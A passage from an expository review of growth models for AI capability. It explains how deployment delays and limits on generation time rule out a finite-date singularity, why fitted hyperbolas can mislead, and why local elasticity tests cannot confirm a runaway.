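Every curve in this section that reaches a singularity at a finite date assumes that progress feeds back into itself without delay. Li and colleagues drop this assumption in a separate version of their model, in which an improvement helps with research only after a fixed deployment time D. Any D above zero removes the singularity. During the next D months, the AI systems doing the research are ones that already exist, so their output is finite. The same is true of each later period of D months, so capability is finite at every date.

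With a delay of three months, double-exponential growth replaces the singularity, and the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof covers only a delay placed this way, and a second, instantaneous feedback channel could bring the singularity back.

This agrees with Ord's argument that a minimum time per round of improvement rules out a singularity. Ord also considers the case where this time, the generation time, keeps shrinking. If the generation times add up to a finite total, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … does, even a fixed gain per round produces a singularity, provided the gains have no upper limit. If they shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the total is infinite, and no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity. Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum, because chip factories take years to develop and training runs take months. Growth would then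 go from exponential at human speed to superexponential for a while, then to a faster exponential, and eventually level off.

Fitting a hyperbola can easily make a period of superexponential growth seem to be heading for a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A hyperbola that matches the first two growth rates has its singularity in the third month, when the measure actually grows by 30%. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

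Jafari and colleagues suggest a test that avoids curve-fitting. It measures the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1%, and treats a value that stays above 1 by a fixed margin as a sign of a runaway. Their theorem is sound, but finite data can't show that the margin will hold. For example, growth proportional to A log(A) has a value of 1 + 1/ln(A), which is above 1 at every level of capability, but the margin shrinks towards zero and the growth never produces a singularity. Ord argues more generally that a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between speed and capability, so no local measurement can confirm or exclude one.

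Ord would still count a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but also recommends collecting another kind of evidence. Companies could report their generation times, meaning how long each round of development takes, especially the training of new models. These times are measured in days, so they don't depend on any scale of intelligence, and a lower limit on them would be visible long before anyone could tell a hyperbola from a double exponential. However, only the companies have these figures.
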